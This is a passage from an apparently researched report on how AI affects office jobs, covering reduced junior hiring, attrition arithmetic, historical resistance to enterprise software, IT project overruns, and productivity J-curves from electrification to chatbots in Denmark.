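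In the two earlier episodes, exposed industries also lost older workers, but this time the number of older workers held steady or rose slightly. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a recession. AI could explain both differences, but Meng and Chen's data can't show that it does. In a second government survey, the relative decline was 12% by one method and 2% by another.

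They also found that the split between hiring and separations depends on which workers are counted. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February counts as both a hire and a separation, but is not on the payroll at the end of the quarter. Counting only people still employed at that point can therefore give a different split from counting everyone hired, even though the change in employment is the same.

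A third study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), compares firms instead of industries, using the online résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. In the latest version, from May 2026, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Juniors at these firms became less likely to leave, but the firms hired so many fewer of them that junior employment still fell.

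Firms that advertise for AI specialists probably differ from those that don't in other ways too, a problem that Raymond and Dillon used contract reviews to avoid. The decline also began surprisingly early, in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and could replace few people. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have been acting on what they expected AI to do. If so, part of the decline resembles anticipatory layoffs, but through reduced hiring, and firms that expected too much of AI may start hiring juniors again.

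Evidence from outside the United States is similar but no more conclusive. British firms with high exposure to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to research summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, finds that demand for senior jobs changed earlier than demand for junior ones, mainly because employers advertised different kinds of senior job. It concludes that AI does not simply shift demand from one level of seniority to another.

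There is good evidence that AI reduces junior hiring in software, but only suggestive evidence that it does so in other office work. The evidence that firms have not responded with mass dismissals is much stronger, because almost every source agrees, including the executives.

### Factory robots and cash machines

Industrial automation in the Netherlands displaced people who already had jobs, whereas German firms that installed robots hired fewer young people. Raymond and Dillon draw this contrast from earlier research and think AI has so far resembled the German case. Both countries restrict dismissals, so the law alone doesn't determine whether current workers or young applicants lose out. The experience of AT&T's long-serving telephone operators showed that high turnover doesn't always protect current workers either.

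Cash machines are the best-known example of a technology that reduced the number of workers each workplace needed in a role, but reduced the total only slightly. The economist James Bessen found that the average American city bank branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of city branches grew by 43%. Together, these changes left 93 tellers for every 100 before, a decline small enough over 16 years to need no dismissals.

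An accounts department has less scope for this, because a company doesn't open more accounts departments when bookkeeping gets cheaper. A bookkeeping firm could grow by taking on small businesses that used to do their own accounts.

### How long it takes to shrink without dismissals

Suppose a department of 1,000 people needs only 700 because of AI, and 12% of its staff leave each year. If the firm hires nobody, 880 people remain after one year, 774 after two and 681 after three, so it reaches its target after about 2.8 years. In general, if a firm needs to cut a share *c* of its staff, a share *q* leaves each year and it replaces a share *r* of those who leave, the time in years is

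ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − *r*)).

If the firm replaces half of the people who leave, the same cut takes 5.8 years.

The 12% turnover rate is an assumption for a settled office, and turnover in some white-collar work is much higher. The firms in the Copilot study hired about 212 technical employees a year for every 823 they had, or 26%. Some of those hires were for growth, so 26% is an upper estimate of annual turnover.

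| Share of staff leaving each year | Years to shrink by 30% with no hiring | Years if the firm replaces half |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 12% | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 26% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Turnover falls when many firms stop hiring at once, because people often leave for a job at another firm. In the ADP data, hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group. If an industry-wide hiring freeze lowered the department's turnover from 12% to 8%, the cut would take 4.3 years instead of 2.8.

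The firm also can't choose who leaves. In the 20-person accounts team, turnover of 12% means two or three departures a year. With no hiring, the team would take about 15 months on average to shrink to 17 people, and four years to shrink to 12. But one of the leavers might be the clerk who remembers which customer gets 60 days to pay, and the manager would have a good case for replacing her. So for many departments, the column for replacing half the leavers is probably more realistic than the column for no hiring.

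Waiting is expensive if AI can already do the work. Before the 1,000-person department gets down to 700 by attrition alone, it pays for about 394 person-years of work it doesn't need. At $70,000 a year, that comes to $28 million, or 1.3 years' salary for each of the 300 surplus posts. If the firm replaces half the leavers, the cost is 2.7 years' salary per post. Dismissing all 300 at once would be cheaper if severance pay, lost knowledge and damaged morale cost less than those surplus salaries. For comparison, Block's restructuring costs equaled about seven months of its projected savings. So a firm that chooses attrition probably doubts that AI can do all the work yet, or thinks dismissals would do a lot of damage, or has managers who don't want to carry them out.

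### Why empty posts meet less resistance

A hiring freeze gives people fewer ways to resist than dismissals do. People whom a firm never hires can't complain to its managers, sue it or withhold what they know about its suppliers, and they usually don't know there was a job to get. Nobody has to choose which colleagues to dismiss. Current employees may even support a freeze because, as Meng and Chen point out, restricting recruitment can protect the people already employed while reducing opportunities for outsiders.

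South Korea may be an example of firms shrinking roles by hiring fewer people. Its leading technology companies used to recruit new software engineers in yearly cohorts and have largely stopped. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that advertised jobs in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of the remaining ones were for beginners. The Bank of Korea thinks the harms of AI fall mainly on people trying to enter the labor market, because wages don't easily fall and employers prefer senior staff. In South Korea too, it is uncertain whether AI caused the drop in hiring.

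During a hiring freeze, the remaining staff must take over the work that AI can't do. A manager who cares mainly about team size loses as much from an empty post as from a dismissal, and should resist both equally. If managers instead want a quiet life, as Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded from American factories, they would resist dismissals and tolerate empty posts. Hiring has fallen without a rise in separations, which fits the second explanation better. This doesn't prove that managers prefer empty posts, since a freeze may simply be harder for them to stop.

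Firms also have ordinary business reasons to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A firm has already paid to train its current staff, and if AI works less well than expected, it can restart hiring more easily than it can get good people back. Hosseini and Lichtinger show in a simple model that a firm will hire less now if it expects AI to take over some work later and finds it costly to adjust its staff, even if nobody in the firm is trying to protect anyone's job.

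The Copilot study gives a rough indication of how strong these reasons are together. The junior programmers whom firms stopped hiring would have done much the same work as their existing juniors. If AI could do that work and nothing discouraged dismissals, firms would have dismissed some of those existing juniors too. There is no sign that they did, so something was protecting them. Severance pay, training, uncertainty about AI and office politics would all have had this effect, and Raymond and Dillon's data can't separate them.

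Political resistance to dismissals slows substitution only if AI removes work faster than employees leave. If AI gradually makes 30% of a department's jobs redundant over three years, the department needs to shrink by about 11% a year. With annual turnover of 12%, it can shrink that fast by not replacing people who leave. Managers who insist on avoiding dismissals then don't delay the substitution, but they make it harder to see because no employee loses a job.

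If AI makes the same 30% redundant within one year, a ban on dismissals would delay substitution by 1.8 years while the firm waits for people to leave, or by 4.8 years if it replaces half the leavers. The firm also can't freeze hiring forever if it wants experienced staff later, because a department that has hired nobody for three years has no one with two years' experience to promote.

### What a recession could change

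A firm that avoids dismissals while business is good may accumulate redundant posts and then remove them all at once in a downturn. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that the United States lost many of its routine jobs this way. Automation steadily reduced the need for these jobs, but since the 1980s most of the losses came in or close to recessions, and the jobs did not return afterward.

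The pattern may be peculiar to America. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017) that employment in other developed countries did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with many routine tasks or many robots. Something other than technology may therefore explain the American pattern.

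If Jaimovich and Siu are right, however, the calm of 2026 is weak evidence of how long surplus office workers will keep their jobs, because the United States has not had a recession since generative AI came into wide use. In a recession, fewer people would resign, so attrition would slow just as owners became less patient. A firm that dismissed people would also attract less criticism, because many others would be doing the same, as happened in Japan in the 1990s.

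## What failed enterprise software projects show about AI rollouts

Before a firm can use AI to shrink its accounts team, it has to get the AI working with its ledgers, suppliers and other departments. Companies faced a similar task in the 1990s, when they began replacing their departments' separate programs with one company-wide system. Those projects give some idea of how long employees can delay new office software and how badly a rollout can go.

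### One database for every department

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is a set of programs for finance, purchasing, production, sales and personnel that share one database. When a salesperson enters an order, the system can change the production plan and stock levels, check the customer's credit, prepare the invoice and order materials from suppliers, without anyone having to type the order in again (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002, *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*).

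This only works if the departments follow the same procedures. Suppose the purchasing department records deliveries every Friday, and the new system won't pay an invoice until someone has recorded the delivery. Purchasing then has to record deliveries sooner, or suppliers will wait for their money. A firm can adjust the software somewhat, but *Learning to Implement Enterprise Systems* (Robey, Ross and Boudreau, 2000) found that firms had to start from what the package could do rather than how managers wanted to work. One manufacturer rewrote the program code to keep its old procedures. Eighteen months after installation, the system ran so badly that the firm had to limit how many people used it at once.

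According to Hitt and colleagues, a typical installation cost about $15 million and took 21 months, and the benefits began after 31 months. About 60% of the money went to setting up, installing and customizing the software.

### The accountants who kept their old ledgers

*Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) is one of the best-known studies of resistance to office software, and it predates ERP. Markus used interviews and internal documents to reconstruct what happened at the Golden Triangle Corporation, a maker of chemicals and energy products with sales of more than $3 billion.

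Each division's accountants had kept their records however they liked and sent summaries to head office. If something unusual had happened, they could account for it before head office or their own general manager saw the figures. In January 1975 the company took this control away by introducing a system that required divisional accountants to enter every transaction in a single database run by the corporate accountants, who could look into a division's figures at any time.

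The corporate accountants were delighted with the system, but an accountant in the first division to use it complained in October 1975 that its only benefit was more detail, and wrote again in August 1977 that he hadn't changed his mind. Another division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, although this doubled the work of recording data. It insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two disagreed, and stopped using them only when someone took them away.

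Markus considers three explanations. The simplest is that the system was bad. It often broke down, reports came late, and an accountant who posted a transaction to an account that didn't exist yet might not learn of the mistake for a week. The divisional accountants entered all the data, so they suffered most from these faults. But the company had fixed most of them by March 1978, and a year later the divisions were still resisting. They had grudgingly accepted the system for taxes and company-wide accounts, but not for analyzing the profits of individual products, which they had always done themselves.

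Another explanation is that nobody had consulted the divisional accountants. The design team, formed in 1972, came entirely from corporate accounting and data processing, and didn't ask them for anything until 1974. Markus agrees that this mattered but asks why the team left them out. The head of corporate accounting was on bad terms with the chemical divisions' controller, who supplied all his data, and he suspected the divisions of hiding things. The software package the company bought allowed each division its own database, but his team spent more than two and a half years modifying it and replaced those databases with a single corporate one. If the divisions had helped design the system, they would probably have objected.

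Markus therefore prefers an explanation based on power, meaning the ability to get one's way against opposition. The system moved control of information from one group to another, so the losers resisted it and the winners welcomed it. This accounts for both the resistance that continued after the repairs and the earlier decision to exclude the divisions.

However, the repairs did not resolve one practical complaint. To get product profits from the new system, the divisional accountants would have had to enter each transaction under one of about a thousand product codes. Their old program already reported those profits with no extra work, so an accountant with no interest in power could reasonably have refused to switch.

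### Why one plant accepted a system that another resisted

In Markus's second case, both sides had a chance to influence the design. A manufacturer's newly formed division cast metal parts at its Athens plant and finished them at its Capital City plant. Athens scrapped about 40% of its castings and often delivered late, and Capital City couldn't see how its orders were progressing. In late 1973 the division's manager began developing a system to track production at both plants and forecast profits.

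*Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981) reports that headquarters expected trouble from the Capital City plant because its manager at the time hid as much information as he could. Instead, Capital City's staff took over much of the design and were using the production system by early 1976. Staff from the Athens plant attended the same planning meetings but held back. They kept using their plant's own program from 1971, even though the designers had copied most of the new one from it. They entered data in the new system only to satisfy headquarters, weekly instead of nightly, and corrected mistakes only in the old one.

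Headquarters set deadlines and added the reports that the Athens staff said they needed, but Athens kept using its old program. In early 1978 a programmer rerouted Athens's entries through the new database on their way to the old program. Headquarters got its data, and the Athens staff hardly noticed the change. But they still ignored the new system's production schedules until 1979, about three years after Capital City started using the system.

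The initial difference can be explained without politics. Capital City had been doing the work by hand, so the new system was a big improvement, while Athens already had a program that worked. Markus accepts this, but points out that Athens didn't change its behavior when headquarters supplied the missing reports. Athens also had a political reason to resist, since the system would let Capital City see Athens's delays and complain about them.

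Markus's account of why staff at Athens stopped resisting the system is less convincing. In 1979 business picked up, and the production controllers could no longer plan everything in their heads. Those responsible for the most products used the system most. Markus says the system now gave them power by helping them cope with uncertainty. But people would behave the same way if they simply used software when it was useful. If every useful tool is a source of power, no case could count against her theory. She describes her evidence from the two cases as little more than suggestive.

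The people in these cases resisted to keep control over information, not to save a large team, so people can resist a system for years even when it threatens no jobs. The accounts manager might accept an AI that matches invoices but object to one that shows the finance director every correction a clerk makes. Markus expects people to resist less when control passes to a superior than when it passes to a colleague of equal rank. If she is right, the manager would object even more to an AI that gave the head of purchasing control over supplier records.

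Robey and colleagues found much less politics at 13 North American manufacturers that had installed ERP systems. The people they interviewed hardly mentioned political motives and talked mostly about how hard it was to learn the software and the new procedures. At one firm, factory workers didn't see the benefit of entering data that the factory never used. At others, people copied data into desktop software or found other ways to keep working as before.

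These interviews are good evidence that politics isn't the only obstacle, but they don't show as clearly that it is a small one, because employees seldom describe their own behavior as political. It can also be hard to tell whether someone is struggling to learn a system or unwilling to use it. One division manager reportedly declared that no computer was going to tell him how to run his business, an objection that more training might not have resolved.

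### How far IT projects run over budget

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from American government agencies and the rest from firms. The data include both the budget and the final cost for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what was budgeted, but the average cost was 1.8 times the budget because a small number went far over. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) projects did better than most, with a median cost of 0.9 times the budget and an average of 1.3 times.

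The distribution has a fat tail, which means that extreme overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that projects costing more than twice their budget follow a power law with an exponent, *a*, of 2.3. The share of these projects that cost more than *x* times their budget is 2/*x* raised to the power *a* − 1. With an exponent of 2.3, 12% of them cost more than ten times their budget. Their average cost, as a multiple of the budget, is

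2 × (*a* − 1)/(*a* − 2),

or 8.7. The average is very sensitive to the exponent.

| Exponent | Share of these projects above ten times budget | Average cost as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9% | 6 |
| 2.3 | 12% | 8.7 |
| 2.1 | 17% | 22 |
| 2.0 | 20% | No finite average |

The exponent typically varied by about 0.2 when the researchers re-estimated it on random resamples of their data, so the table's first three rows are all plausible. A company that has run 10 or 20 projects can learn little from its own average, because one disaster could change that average completely.

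Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that cost overruns for IT projects have no finite average. They base this on projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7 and 19 times the budget, where the power-law exponent falls below 2 and the average is no longer finite. But their best fit for the whole tail is an exponent of 2.3, which gives a finite average, although the variance is infinite. The claim therefore depends on a few extreme projects. The most extreme was a small software customization with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

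The paper also made large overruns seem more common than they were in its data, by putting 26.5% of projects in the tail. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification* that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. The tail is 10.6% of all 4,677 projects. So 60% of the projects finished within budget, and about one in ten cost more than double their budget. The true record is probably somewhat worse, because the data exclude canceled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part.

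Delays matter more than cost overruns for how quickly AI could replace jobs, and they are less extreme. The researchers had schedules for 962 projects. Among those that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned, the exponent was 3.3. By the same formulas, with 1.08 in place of 2, these projects took 1.9 times as long as planned on average, and about a quarter took more than twice as long. At that average, a rollout planned for 21 months would take about 40. That delay would be serious for a company, but far shorter than the decades AT&T took.

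Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that links between parts of a system cause the worst overruns. In their simulation, a project has 300 parts, about half of which affect no others, while one affects 75. A problem starts in a random part and spreads along the links. Across 5,000 runs, the overruns had a fat tail with an exponent of 2.5. The simulation shows that links between parts could produce a fat tail, but not that they did so in real projects, because the researchers chose both the links and the size of the initial problems.

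### Two projects that went wrong

*Learning from adopters' experiences with ERP* (Markus, Axline and colleagues, 2000) studied 16 companies and deliberately included many with problems. One was a manufacturer with 7,000 employees and 170 sites, formed in 1997 when two firms of similar size merged. It planned to spend $133.5 million over 30 months on an ERP system for about 500 simultaneous users. That was 11% of a year's revenue, while even expensive systems usually cost 2% to 3%. The company canceled the project in 1999 after spending $70 million.

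The company had a technical problem deciding which version of the software to install. It also had a managerial problem, because it was trying to build a common system before it had combined the two businesses. Politics may have made this harder, since people from each firm would want their own procedures to become the standard, but that is a guess.

Birmingham City Council in Britain provides a better-documented failure. In April 2022 it replaced a heavily customized SAP system with one from Oracle, according to Computer Weekly. The budget was £19 million. Eichler (2025) reports in *IT woes to cost Birmingham City Council more than £90m* that in February 2025 the council's auditor, Grant Thornton, estimated the project would go at least £90 million over budget and expected the council to have no functioning finance system until at least 2026. That overrun would bring the total to at least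 £109 million, or 5.7 times the budget. By Flyvbjerg and colleagues' estimates, about one in 37 IT projects goes that far over.

For more than two years, the system couldn't reliably account for cash and income without a lot of manual work by the finance team, according to *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*. Managers had decided to launch it while many parts of the project were incomplete. An auditor from Grant Thornton blamed "optimism bias", Computer Weekly reported. The auditors also found that oversight by councilors and senior officials was "absent or ineffective", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*.

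The political cause was that officials did not pass on bad news. The auditors described a culture in which such news was unwelcome or officials felt uncomfortable reporting it. In June 2023 the council's leaders still believed that another £46 million would fix the urgent problems. If officials kept quiet to protect themselves, their silence was political, but it would have made a premature launch more likely, whereas the headcount-protection view predicts delay. The managers who pretend that AI did their work could similarly encourage premature job cuts.

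Grant Thornton's findings have official standing because the firm made them under the law on local audits (Birmingham City Council, *Notice of Public Interest Report*, 2025). But the firm was also a party to an argument about the council's finances. In September 2023 the council issued a notice that amounted to declaring bankruptcy. Brackley and Leaver (2024) argue in *Value for money and accountability* that the crisis was first attributed to a possibly overstated bill for equal-pay claims, and that this drew attention away from Oracle. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that the report was significantly inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role as auditor.

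### Whether successful systems reduced staff

Disasters like Birmingham's are not typical. Hitt and colleagues used SAP's American sales records from 1986 to 1998 to compare about 350 companies that installed its ERP system with other listed companies. The adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive, depending on the calculation, and had higher sales per employee. Better-run companies may have been more likely to buy the system, but adopters also performed better during installation than they had before. Some of those gains disappeared after the projects ended, although there were few data from that period.

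Higher sales per employee don't prove that anyone lost a job, because sales may have grown while staff numbers stayed the same. But the productivity figures do allow a rough estimate of how many jobs the software could have replaced. In the calculation that gives a 4.2% productivity difference, cutting the payroll by 1% lowers output by about 0.65% if the firm keeps the same equipment. If the software caused the whole difference and was used only to save on staff, the firm could produce as much as before with a payroll about 6% smaller. The share of jobs could be much larger in an accounts department, where ERP automates invoices directly, but it was modest for the average firm.

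Markus and colleagues found that some companies got back to normal operations only by permanently adding staff and expecting less from each employee. At Birmingham, the finance team had to do by hand what the software should have done. A bad AI rollout could similarly create work for the accounts team for a year or more.

A project can also achieve its goal even if most of the planned software is never installed. Another company in the study installed only 15% of the functions it had planned, yet said it had reduced its inventories by as much as it wanted.

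### How far the comparison with AI holds

A clerk can start using an AI assistant today to draft a letter to a supplier, without the company moving its records or retraining its purchasing staff. If the letter is bad, the clerk can write another one. An ERP system needs months of preparation before anyone can use it for real work, and going back is expensive. Extreme cost overruns should therefore be much rarer with simple AI tools than with company-wide systems.

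AI is also easier to improve once it is in place. Some companies that Markus and colleagues studied had such a bad experience with their first ERP system that they refused to upgrade it. An AI supplier can switch to a better model without changing the interface, so a poor start is less likely to leave the accounts team with a bad tool for years.

Agents can sometimes get around resistance as well. At Athens, headquarters stopped needing the staff's cooperation once the programmer rerouted their data. An agent that reads the accounts team's existing files could do something similar without a new database. But getting people to act on information is harder than collecting it without their help, and Athens went on planning its production as before.

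AI rollouts resemble enterprise software projects more closely when an agent does more than read and draft. Before it can pay suppliers, IT has to give it an account with permission to make payments, purchasing has to keep the supplier records accurate, and the finance director has to decide who answers for a wrong payment. Any of them can delay the rollout, for good or bad reasons. Connecting the agent to more systems also makes mistakes more expensive. Hitt and colleagues warned that small errors could spread quickly through an integrated ERP system, and an agent that misreads a supplier's bank details could repeat the error on hundreds of invoices before anyone checks.

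An AI assistant is easy to start using, but it lets a company put off redesigning its work indefinitely, which is a drawback for firms that hope to save on staff. ERP forced departments to agree on common procedures, which was painful but produced much of the benefit. Robey and colleagues found that firms that installed the software first and redesigned their work later also delayed much of the gain they hoped for.

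### The report that 95% of AI pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, said that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted figure on AI projects, but newspapers misreported it as showing that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The report distinguished general chatbots from AI tools built for a particular task or built into a firm's systems. About 60% of organizations had looked into the second kind, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one to successful use. About one in four organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The other 95% of all organizations includes 40% that had never considered such a tool and 40% that had looked into one but had not run a pilot. The report put successful use of general chatbots at 40%.

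The evidence behind these numbers was thin. It came from interviews at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 executives at four conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. None of these was a random sample. A tool counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the researchers were mostly collecting opinions. A project only a few months old could easily count as a failure. The group also develops technology for connecting AI agents, which the report presented as part of the solution.

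Still, the history of ERP would lead us to expect the gap between chatbots and built-in tools. Employees can adopt a chatbot on their own, whereas they need other people's data and permission to use a tool that handles the firm's records. But we can't tell from a pilot's failure whether the AI, the firm's records or its politics were to blame.

Newer evidence is more favorable. In the 2026 survey described by Wharton Executive Education, more than a quarter of even the skeptical middle managers reported significant returns. These are also opinions, and the survey covered larger companies and asked a different question, so the results don't show that the success rate rose from 5%. But they make it unlikely that almost no one is benefiting.

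A technology can spread quickly despite a high failure rate. Robey and colleagues mention critics in the late 1990s who thought about half of ERP projects failed to deliver the expected benefits. By then, according to Hitt and colleagues, more than 60% of multinational firms had installed an ERP system.

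## Why productivity gains arrive years after the technology

When large companies were installing ERP systems in the 1990s, economists were still waiting for computers to make the whole economy more productive. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains did arrive, but decades after the first business computers. If AI follows the same course, companies could use it for years before it lets them do the same work with noticeably fewer people. Such a delay could happen even without resistance from managers, since new technologies have also been slow to pay off where nobody had much reason to obstruct them.

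### Electric motors in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David responded to Solow's puzzle by comparing computers with electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors didn't supply half of that power until around 1920.

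Steam-powered factories were laid out around one large engine, which turned a shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to every machine. History News Network describes factories stacked on many floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then put the machines on one floor, arrange them in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that electricity saved energy but, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labor and equipment.

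An accounts team that uses AI only to draft its usual emails is much like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old shafts.

Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, quotes David's finding that factory electrification gained no real momentum until after 1914–17. David attributed the delay largely to cost. Power from utilities became much cheaper in those years, and until then it made no sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. In the 1920s, 40 years after the first generating stations, annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher than in the decade before. The spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that increase.

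David's explanation for the delay doesn't depend on foremen disliking the new layouts, though some may have. An owner who wanted only profit would also have kept a sound building for another 15 years.

### Computers and the revival of the 1990s

Economists usually measure a technology's contribution with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional labor and capital. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that it grew by about 1.4% a year in the United States between 1890 and 1966. Between 1966 and 1989, while companies were buying computers, it grew by 0.04% a year. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996.

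Labor productivity growth then sped up, about 24 years after Intel released its first microprocessor. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) dates the boom to 1995–2004 and says that labor productivity grew about twice as fast then as in the 2010s, when it grew by about 1.5% a year.

David thought the delay reflected a slow transition to new skills, new forms of organization and new regulations, which typically takes decades. But he also discussed a simpler explanation by the economist Daniel Sichel. Computer hardware and software earned such a small share of national income that even fast growth in them could add little to overall growth. Between 1987 and 1993, the stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of income, while software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its share gives a combined contribution of about 0.26 percentage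 points a year. If Sichel was right, companies may have been using their computers well but had too few of them. David accepted the calculation but said it didn't explain why productivity growth from other sources collapsed.

Evidence from individual firms fits David's explanation better. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large, presumably because the firms had changed how they worked.

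*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) used a survey of work practices at about 300 large American firms to study those changes. Firms with more computers tended to have more skilled staff, rely more on teams and give employees more say over their work. Computers also contributed more to output in firms that worked this way. In an earlier summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralized work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old practices could end up worse off than if they had not bought them. These are comparisons between firms, so good management may explain part of the difference.

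### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a useful technology can make productivity appear to fall. Companies that adopt it must also invest in things such as new procedures, training and cleaner data. Their own employees do much of this work, and national statistics count the hours they spend on it but not what it produces.

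The usual calculation of total factor productivity growth is

*y* − *sl* − (1 − *s*)*k*,

where *y*, *l* and *k* are the growth rates of output, labor and capital, and *s* is labor's share of income. If employees stop processing invoices to redesign the process, *y* falls while *l* stays the same, so productivity falls. Later the new process raises *y*, but *k* doesn't include it because nobody recorded it as capital. Productivity then seems to rise for no reason.

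In a simplified version of their argument that ignores depreciation, the error in measured productivity growth is about

(*r*Δ*N* − Δ*U*)/*Y*.

*N* is the accumulated value of the unmeasured investments, *r* is what they earn each year, *U* is the amount invested in the current year, *Y* is measured output, and Δ is the change from the year before. When firms start investing, *U* jumps and *N* is still small, so the error is negative. Once they have built up *N* and invest less, the error is positive.

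Suppose a company has 100 office employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For two years, it assigns five of them to redesign work around AI. Suppose also that their work is worth the $500,000 a year it costs, and that each year's work returns 30% of that amount annually, starting the following year.

| Year | Employees redesigning work | Measured output | Change in output per employee |
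|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | |
| 1 | 5 | $9.5 million | −5% |
| 2 | 5 | $9.65 million | +1.6% |
| 3 | 0 | $10.3 million | +6.7% |
| 4 | 0 | $10.3 million | 0% |

The company ends up 3% more productive, but its measured productivity first falls 5% and later makes a misleading 6.7% jump. It doesn't make up for the lost output until near the end of the fifth year. By year 3 it could produce its original $10 million with about 97 people, but in the first two years it has nobody to spare. A shareholder looking at the company in year 1 would see an AI program, lower output and an unchanged payroll, and might well suspect the managers of obstruction.

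Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure if unmeasured investments in computers and software were counted. They had to infer the value of those investments from share prices, which can also be high because investors are too optimistic or a company has little competition.

People could use the theory to excuse almost any disappointing technology by saying that the gains have yet to arrive. It therefore needs evidence from firms whose productivity has fallen and then risen. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing this, using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Those that adopted AI lost 1.33 percentage points of productivity in the short run. After a correction for which kinds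 of firms choose AI, the estimated loss was around 60 points, which is so large that its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Surviving firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, but this comparison may leave out early adopters that failed.

Older businesses lost the most productivity. About a third of their loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production, such as tracking targets, which suggests they had reorganized their work badly. The study covers AI in factories before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that productivity dips than of how far it will dip in offices.

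### What Danish workers did with the time they saved

Time saved on one task shows up in national statistics only if the saving is large enough to matter to a whole job and someone uses the freed time. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tracked this in Denmark by linking surveys to government records of earnings and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers.

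About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and only 6% prohibited it. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had still tried a chatbot at work. The share was 93% where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. At those employers, 19% of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

By December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, chatbots had not measurably changed the earnings or hours of Danish workers who used them. Humlum and Vestergaard compared these workers with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, before and after the release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed their staff numbers relative to others either. Danish employers can dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, so strict labor law doesn't explain these results.

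Small time savings explain much of the delay. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated that AI saved an average of 3% of working time. That is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, or 24 hours for a team of 20, which is less than one full-time job even if all the saved time could be combined. Controlled experiments have found much larger gains, but usually on tasks that suit AI.

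The savings were too small for the study to show whether firms wasted them. Encouragement alone raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot from 41% to 76%. If every user saved 3% of their work time and employers used all of that time to cut positions, staff at the encouraging workplaces would have shrunk by only about 1% relative to the others, a difference the study could easily have missed.

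The workers' own answers are more informative about what happens to the saved time. Of the workers who used AI, 85% put some of that time into other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. The accounts manager who uses 120 saved hours to keep all 20 people busy is therefore doing something normal. It may also be good for the company, but we can't tell from the survey what the other tasks were worth.

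Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* is more pessimistic about that. It reports that teams with AI save about five hours per person a week, nearly as much as the accounts team in the earlier example, but spend most of that time on tasks that add no value. Gartner sells advice on managing such teams and doesn't explain how it decided which tasks add value.

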